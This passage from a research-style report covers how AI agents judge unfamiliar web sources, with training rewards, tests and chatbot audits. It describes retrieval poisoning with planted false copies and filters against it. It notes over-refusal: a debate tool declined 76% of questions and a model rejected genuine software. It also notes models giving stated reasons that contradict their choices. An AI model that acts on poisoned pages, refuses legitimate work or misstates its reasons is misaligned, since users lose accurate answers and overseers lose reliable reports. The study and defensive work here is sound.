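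However, the weights train the agent to act as though half of all new pages were true, which would make it too trusting where only a fifth are. A developer could avoid this by having the agent state a probability for each page and scoring those probabilities on the unweighted mix. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) does something similar for answers by combining a reward for being right with a Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). On average, the reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right.

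In the example, an agent that gives every page 0% has an average squared error of 0.20, and one that gives every page 20% has 0.16. An agent that investigates should give 50% to pages that pass its checks and 6% to the rest, which reduces the error to about 0.12. That improves on 0.16 by only 0.04 per page, and each investigation carries a penalty of 0.05, so the agent would score better by giving every page 20% without checking. The developer has to make the penalty for searching small enough, or the penalty for errors large enough, that investigating improves the agent's score.

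The share of honest newcomers should also vary between invented webs, so that no fixed estimate of it works in all of them. For some questions, only a new site should have the true answer. The developer should reward the final answer as well as the stated probability, because *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a suggested answer can determine a model's own answer even after the model has checked and explicitly rejected it.

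Researchers have tried parts of this design, such as penalties for wrong answers and rewards for stated confidence. Nobody seems to have trained agents on invented publishers with owners, archives and registers to investigate. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) is the closest precedent for penalising both misplaced trust and misplaced doubt. Training models only to resist persuasion cut their rate of accepting misinformation by 46 percentage points, but it also made them reject correct challenges to their own wrong answers. Training them only to accept persuasion made them more gullible. Training them to do both gave the best overall accuracy when someone challenged their answers.

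### Training, prompts and external tools

Prompts are the cheapest remedy, but they did little in several of the experiments already described. *EchoSpec* makes the most direct comparison, since it tested prompts, external tools and training on the same model and questions:

| Method | Switched to the false claim, one copy | Switched to the false claim, eight copies | Correct with eight copies |
|---|---|---|---|
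| No defence | 41.9% | 58.8% | 5.5% |
| Defensive prompt | 42.1% | 61.0% | 4.7% |
| Removing near-duplicates | 41.3% | 63.0% | 4.8% |
| TrustRAG, a filter that removes clusters of suspicious passages | 35.4% | 22.8% | 9.4% |
| *EchoSpec* training | 14.3% | 28.9% | 16.7% |
| *EchoSpec* training and TrustRAG | 13.8% | 12.8% | 19.0% |

Removing near-duplicates probably failed because the copies had different wording. TrustRAG beat training when there were eight copies, presumably because a large cluster is easier to detect, but it did much worse with a single false page. TrustRAG can only remove passages the agent has retrieved, while the trained agent was more likely to find the original evidence. Combining TrustRAG with training worked best.

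The scores are low partly because the questions were hard. Even without false copies, untrained models answered only about a fifth of them correctly. Yang and colleagues designed both the training and the test, so *EchoSpec* had an advantage over tools built for other purposes.

Another external tool has several instances of a model debate the retrieved documents. It cut the share of switched answers to 7.4% when there was one false copy, but declined to answer 76% of the questions when there were none.

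## Testing whether the judgement is sound

To find out whether training or another method has improved an agent's judgement, a tester needs some sources known to be good and some known to be bad. This is difficult with unrated sources because nobody has assessed them yet.

### Where the right answers come from

The easiest method is to record the agent's verdict on a new site, wait for NewsGuard or Media Bias/Fact Check to rate it, and then compare the two. The agent can't have copied a rating that didn't exist yet. But raters never rate most small sites, so the agent's verdicts on those couldn't be checked this way. A site can also change between the verdict and the rating.

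Testers then have to decide which ratings count as good. *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* (2026) calls a site reliable if its combined score from Lin and colleagues is above 0.66. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, set the threshold at 0.7 on the same scale. Trusting a site that scores 0.68 would therefore count as correct under the first threshold but not the second.

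Fact-checking a random sample of each site's claims comes closest to measuring reliability itself, but it is slow. Checking 20 claims from each of 200 sites, at half an hour per claim, would take 2,000 hours, or about a year for one person. If 18 of a site's 20 sampled claims are true, the share of all its claims that are true could still plausibly be from 68% to 99%. Checkers will also be unable to settle some claims, possibly the most important ones.

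In an invented web, every page has a known answer, but the designers also invent the deceivers. An agent may learn to catch the kinds of lies the designers thought of and miss the kinds that real publishers use. The designers also choose how many bad sites there are, which greatly affects the results.

Human experts can investigate real sites without seeing the agent's verdict or any published rating. They can use evidence that agents rarely get, such as a phone call to the supposed owner. At least two experts should judge each site separately, so the tester can see how often they disagree. But experts can share a prejudice, for example against amateurish websites.

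A sensible compromise is to fact-check samples from a few hundred sites and have blinded experts decide questions of identity and motive. Sites the experts disagree about should stay in the test as a separate group, because an agent's judgement of them should also be uncertain.

### Five tests

A tester can start with domains registered after the model's training ended, to see whether the agent can judge a site it could not have memorised. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* tested DCEF alongside an older method that asks a language model about each site by name. The older method matched the human ratings for factual accuracy 85% of the time, but most of its mistakes were on the 30 new sites, which made up about a tenth of the sites.

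Recent questions alone aren't enough. *LiveNewsBench* (2026) tests agents on fresh news but allows only a fixed list of established outlets, such as Reuters and Fox News, so it can't show how an agent treats a new source. The tester also has to check that a new domain isn't just an existing publisher's new address, and keep rating sites out of the search results.

Next, the tester shows the agent the same text under different source names. Apart from random variation between runs, any change in the verdict must come from the name. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) used this design, comparing verdicts on texts with no named source to verdicts on the same texts attributed, truly or falsely, to particular AI models. To test how the agent treats unfamiliar publishers, the tester should use names that carry no real information, such as those of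 two invented newspapers from different countries.

Ashkinaze and colleagues also varied how accurate the claim was. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told each model that a named news site had given a figure between a third of the true value and three times it. They recorded how far the model moved its answer. When two sites differed in reliability, the models moved their answers further for the more reliable one about as often as chance would predict. A site's popularity affected them roughly twice as much as its reliability, though neither had much effect.

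Newer and larger models in that study were better at accepting figures that improved their answers, but no better at favouring reliable sites. The newest model tested was GPT-5. All 132 sites already had published ratings, but the design would work just as well with new sites once fact-checkers had checked a sample of their claims.

The third test compares new sites with equally good established ones. The tester finds pages on both that make the same claims, has fact-checkers confirm them, and records which page the agent relies on. Some preference for the established site is reasonable before the agent has checked anything. The tester then measures how much of that preference remains after the agent has confirmed the new site's owner and several of its claims. If the agent chooses the established page 70% of the time before those checks and 69% after, the new site had almost no way to earn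 its trust.

Planted pages test gullibility only if honest new pages appear among them. If every new domain in the test is fake, an agent can get a perfect score by rejecting all new domains. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused a fake add-on but also often rejected genuine software, would have looked faultless on such a test. The honest and planted pages should match in age, design and search rank, but differ in facts an investigator could discover, such as whether the owner appears in a company register.

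Finally, the tester repeats all this outside American politics and in other languages. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government when asked in Chinese than in English. NPR also reports that Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools make more errors where questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. That is probably true of many subjects in smaller languages.

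The tester should publish a separate result for each language. The 2025 EBU and BBC report is one model. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters reviewed chatbots' answers and compared the results across countries and languages. The tester should also vary the user's attitude. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) asked about each claim both as a fact-checker and as someone who already believed it.

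### When most accusations are wrong

An agent can judge most good and bad sites correctly and still be wrong about most of the sites it flags as bad. Suppose it judges 92% of each kind correctly, and 50 of the 1,000 new sites it meets are bad. It flags 46 of the bad sites and 8% of the 950 good ones, which is 76. So 76 of the 122 sites it flags, or 62%, are actually good.

If b is the share of sites that are bad, s the share of bad sites the agent flags and f the share of good sites it flags, then:

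share of accusations that are wrong = (1 − b)f / ((1 − b)f + bs)

With s at 0.92 and f at 0.08, the result depends heavily on b:

| Share of new sites that are bad | Accusations that are wrong | Bad sites among those the agent clears |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 44% |
| 50% | 8% | 8% |
| 20% | 26% | 2% |
| 5% | 62% | 0.5% |

A test set with equal numbers of good and bad sites corresponds to the 50% row. A developer who sees 8% there and releases the agent where 5% of sites are bad will accuse far more honest publishers than expected. If spammers made 90% of the new sites, accusations are nearly always right, but almost half the sites that pass are bad. DCEF's 92% also came from a balanced set, so the same caution applies.

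A flag is still useful in the 5% case because it raises the chance that a site is bad to 38%. That's a good reason to investigate or to withhold a drug dose, but not to tell a user that the site is fake. A second check with the same accuracy would cut the share of accusations that are wrong to 13%, if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. Two checks that both respond to an amateurish page would do much worse.

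To catch 92% of bad sites with no more than one in ten of its accusations wrong, the agent could flag only about one good site in 190. To be 95% confident that the agent meets this limit, a tester would have to see it judge about 560 good sites without a mistake. Most of the test sets described so far are much too small for that.

The developer also has to estimate b, which varies from place to place. In *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection*, the sites shared on Telegram averaged 0.59 on the scale from Lin and colleagues, while the most common sites on Twitter mostly scored between 0.6 and 1. The best estimate would come from having people check a random sample of the unfamiliar sites that the agent itself retrieves.

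### Scoring stated probabilities

An agent that gives probabilities instead of verdicts lets the developer set different thresholds for trusting sites about boots and sites about medicine. Those probabilities are calibrated if they match how often sites prove reliable. For example, about 80% of the sites that the agent gives an 80% chance of being reliable should prove reliable.

Calibration alone isn't enough. If half of all new sites are reliable, an agent that gives every site 50% is perfectly calibrated and can't tell any of them apart. The Brier score, which averages the squared errors, also rewards telling them apart. The outcome here is 1 for a reliable site and 0 for an unreliable one, and a lower score is better. Here are six invented judgements:

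| New site | Outcome | Agent's probability that it is reliable | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local newsroom | 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Beekeepers' association | 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| Small Icelandic news site | 1 | 0.3 | 0.49 |
| Fake clinic | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Copy of a shoe shop | 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Partisan site posing as a newspaper | 0 | 0.6 | 0.36 |

The errors add up to 0.95, so the Brier score is 0.95/6, or 0.16. An agent that gave every site 50% would score 0.25. Most of the agent's error comes from two sites, one it wrongly distrusted and one it wrongly trusted.

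The tester should average these two kinds of error separately. Here the average is 0.18 for the reliable sites and 0.14 for the unreliable ones. Separate averages matter more when one group is rare. If 95% of sites are reliable and an agent gives every site a 95% chance of being reliable, its overall score is 0.05, which looks good, but its score on the unreliable sites is 0.90.

When the agent gives plain verdicts, the tester should report the share of bad sources it relied on, the share of good ones it rejected, and how often it declined to judge. Breaking these figures down by language, size and political leaning would show which kinds of honest publishers the agent rejects most often.

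### Confidence and the strength of evidence

A model's confidence should rise when it gets better evidence. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) tested this in *From Evidence to Belief* with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both now obsolete. They gave the models science questions along with evidence that contained the right answer. One comparison was between evidence from a highly reputable source and evidence from an anonymous post or private individual. Others varied the evidence's detail, its age and whether it came from an experiment.

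The models stated higher confidence when the evidence was stronger. A difference this large would arise by chance only 1.5% of the time if evidence strength had no effect. But the models were more accurate and better calibrated when the source was anonymous than when it was reputable. The reputable label apparently raised their confidence but not their accuracy.

Kim and colleagues measured calibration with the expected calibration error. To calculate it, they grouped answers by stated confidence, found the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 70% of them right, and 40 answers at 60% confidence and gets 60% right. The error is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.12.

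The results also depended on how the researchers measured confidence. When they asked each question several times and measured how consistent the answers were, stronger evidence usually raised both confidence and accuracy. The probabilities that the models assigned to their own words did not reliably reflect the strength of the evidence.

Because both kinds of source gave the right answer, this comparison can't show whether a reputable label makes a model believe a falsehood. A separate experiment used false evidence but didn't vary its source. Given that evidence, GPT-3.5 solved 2% of a set of maths problems and stated an average confidence of 93%. A complete test would include both true and false claims from each kind of source, reputable and anonymous.

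### Audits and benchmarks of cited sources

These experiments require control over what the agent reads, which outsiders rarely have with a commercial chatbot. They can still audit how the chatbot uses the live web.

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, reports an early test of eight AI search tools by the Tow Center. Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar took ten random articles from each of 20 publishers and chose an excerpt from each article that led to the original within Google's first three results. They gave the excerpts to each tool and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and link. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles and signalled doubt only 15 times.

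Those products have changed a lot since then. The test also measured whether a tool could identify a source, which is a different skill from judging its credibility.

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SourceBench*, tried to measure the quality of sources. They took 20 questions from each of five existing collections, covering shopping, multi-step research, fact-checking, debates and questions from Quora. A language model then scored 3,996 pages that 12 AI and search systems had cited or returned. It gave each page 1 to 5 points for eight qualities, and relevance, accuracy and neutrality counted for more than the other five. GPT-5 came first with 89.1 out of 100, and the other systems scored between 78.3 and 83.4.

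One of the eight qualities is the domain's authority, and only domains with an established reputation get full marks. Grok 4.1 Fast came second, but it would have come tenth if it had cited equally good pages from sites that scored 2 for authority. Optimising an agent for this benchmark would therefore train it to avoid sources with no track record.

The scoring also rests on little data. Two graduate students graded 45 pages by hand, and the researchers appear to have used the same pages to set up the scoring model and to check it. The model's freshness scores were off by an average of 0.91 points on a five-point scale. One of the researchers is affiliated with the company behind Gensee, the search tool that ranked third.

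Good sources don't guarantee a correct answer. In Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, Claude had the best average score for source quality, but 41% of its answers contained at least one factual error, compared with about 9% for ChatGPT.

Journalists and fact-checkers usually start from falsehoods instead. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put ten false claims to 11 chatbots. NPR and NewsGuard wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. Several of these audits report similar figures for quite different failures:

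| Audit | How the questions were chosen | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia Journalism Review | Excerpts that Google could trace | Misidentifying the article | Over 60% |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | False claims in the news | Repeating the claim | Over 28% |
| NPR | False stories from three states and their allies | Not fully debunking the story | About 25% |
| Forum AI | News topics, including voting | Any factual error in the answer | About 30% |
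| Seo and colleagues | Stack Exchange questions on subjects with commercial interests | Citing an unsuitable type of source | 27% |

The audits in the last four rows test for different failures, so they don't show that chatbots fail about a quarter of the time. An answer that repeats no false claim but gets one date wrong and cites a personal blog could pass two of those audits and fail two others. The questions also differ in difficulty. Google objected that NPR's queries were rare and unlike normal use, which is a fair objection to treating the result as an everyday error rate but a weaker one to a test of how chatbots cope with false stories.

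Refusals make error rates harder to compare over time. NewsGuard reported in September 2025 that chatbots had previously declined some of its questions but now answered all of them, and were wrong 35% of the time. When chatbots stop declining questions, their error rate can rise even if they are no worse at recognising falsehoods.

A single run can also mislead, because chatbots' answers vary. The Tow Center ran each query once. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact staff asked the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and marked the answers by hand. They asked their questions about circulating falsehoods both before and after Full Fact published its own articles. The earlier answers test judgement better, because the chatbots could not simply find and repeat Full Fact's conclusion.

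### Testing the reasons a model gives

An agent may say that it trusted a page because of its named editor when the publisher's name made the difference. Models' stated preferences sometimes contradicted their choices in *Whose Facts Win?*, so a plausible explanation isn't enough. A tester can check the explanation by changing the page:

1. Have the agent judge the page several times and list its reasons. The spread of its answers shows how much they vary by chance.
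2. Remove one stated reason at a time and leave everything else alone. Trust should fall.
3. Change something that the agent did not mention, such as the publisher's name or the page's search rank. Trust should stay about the same.
4. Record what the agent does as well as what it says, including whether it repeats the claim or searches again.

Suppose an agent gives a page an 80% chance of being reliable and cites the named editor as the reason. Its estimate varies by 3 points across repeated runs. Removing the editor lowers the estimate to 78%, which is within that variation, so there is no sign that the editor affected the judgement. Restoring the editor and changing the newspaper's name at the top to a different invented one lowers the estimate to 55%, so the name clearly affected it.

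Removing reasons one at a time can miss some that affect the agent's judgement. If a named editor and a listed address would each be enough to convince the agent, removing only one won't change its judgement, so the tester should also remove both together.

A rating may also change when the agent's behaviour does not. In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), researchers told language models that a proposed answer was their own or that another assistant had written it. The models rated answers labelled as their own slightly higher, but corrected all the wrong answers under both labels. A tester who looked only at the ratings would have overestimated the effect of the label.

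Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can test causes more directly. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) identified a feature associated with credibility inside a model that processes images and text. Steering the model toward low credibility lowered its score for the New York Times from 6.25 to 2.62. This shows that the feature can affect the score, but the study covered only eight news brands. Nobody knows yet whether the same feature is active when a model reads a page from a publisher it has never encountered. If it is, a tester could suppress it and see whether the agent reaches the same verdict for the reasons it gave.
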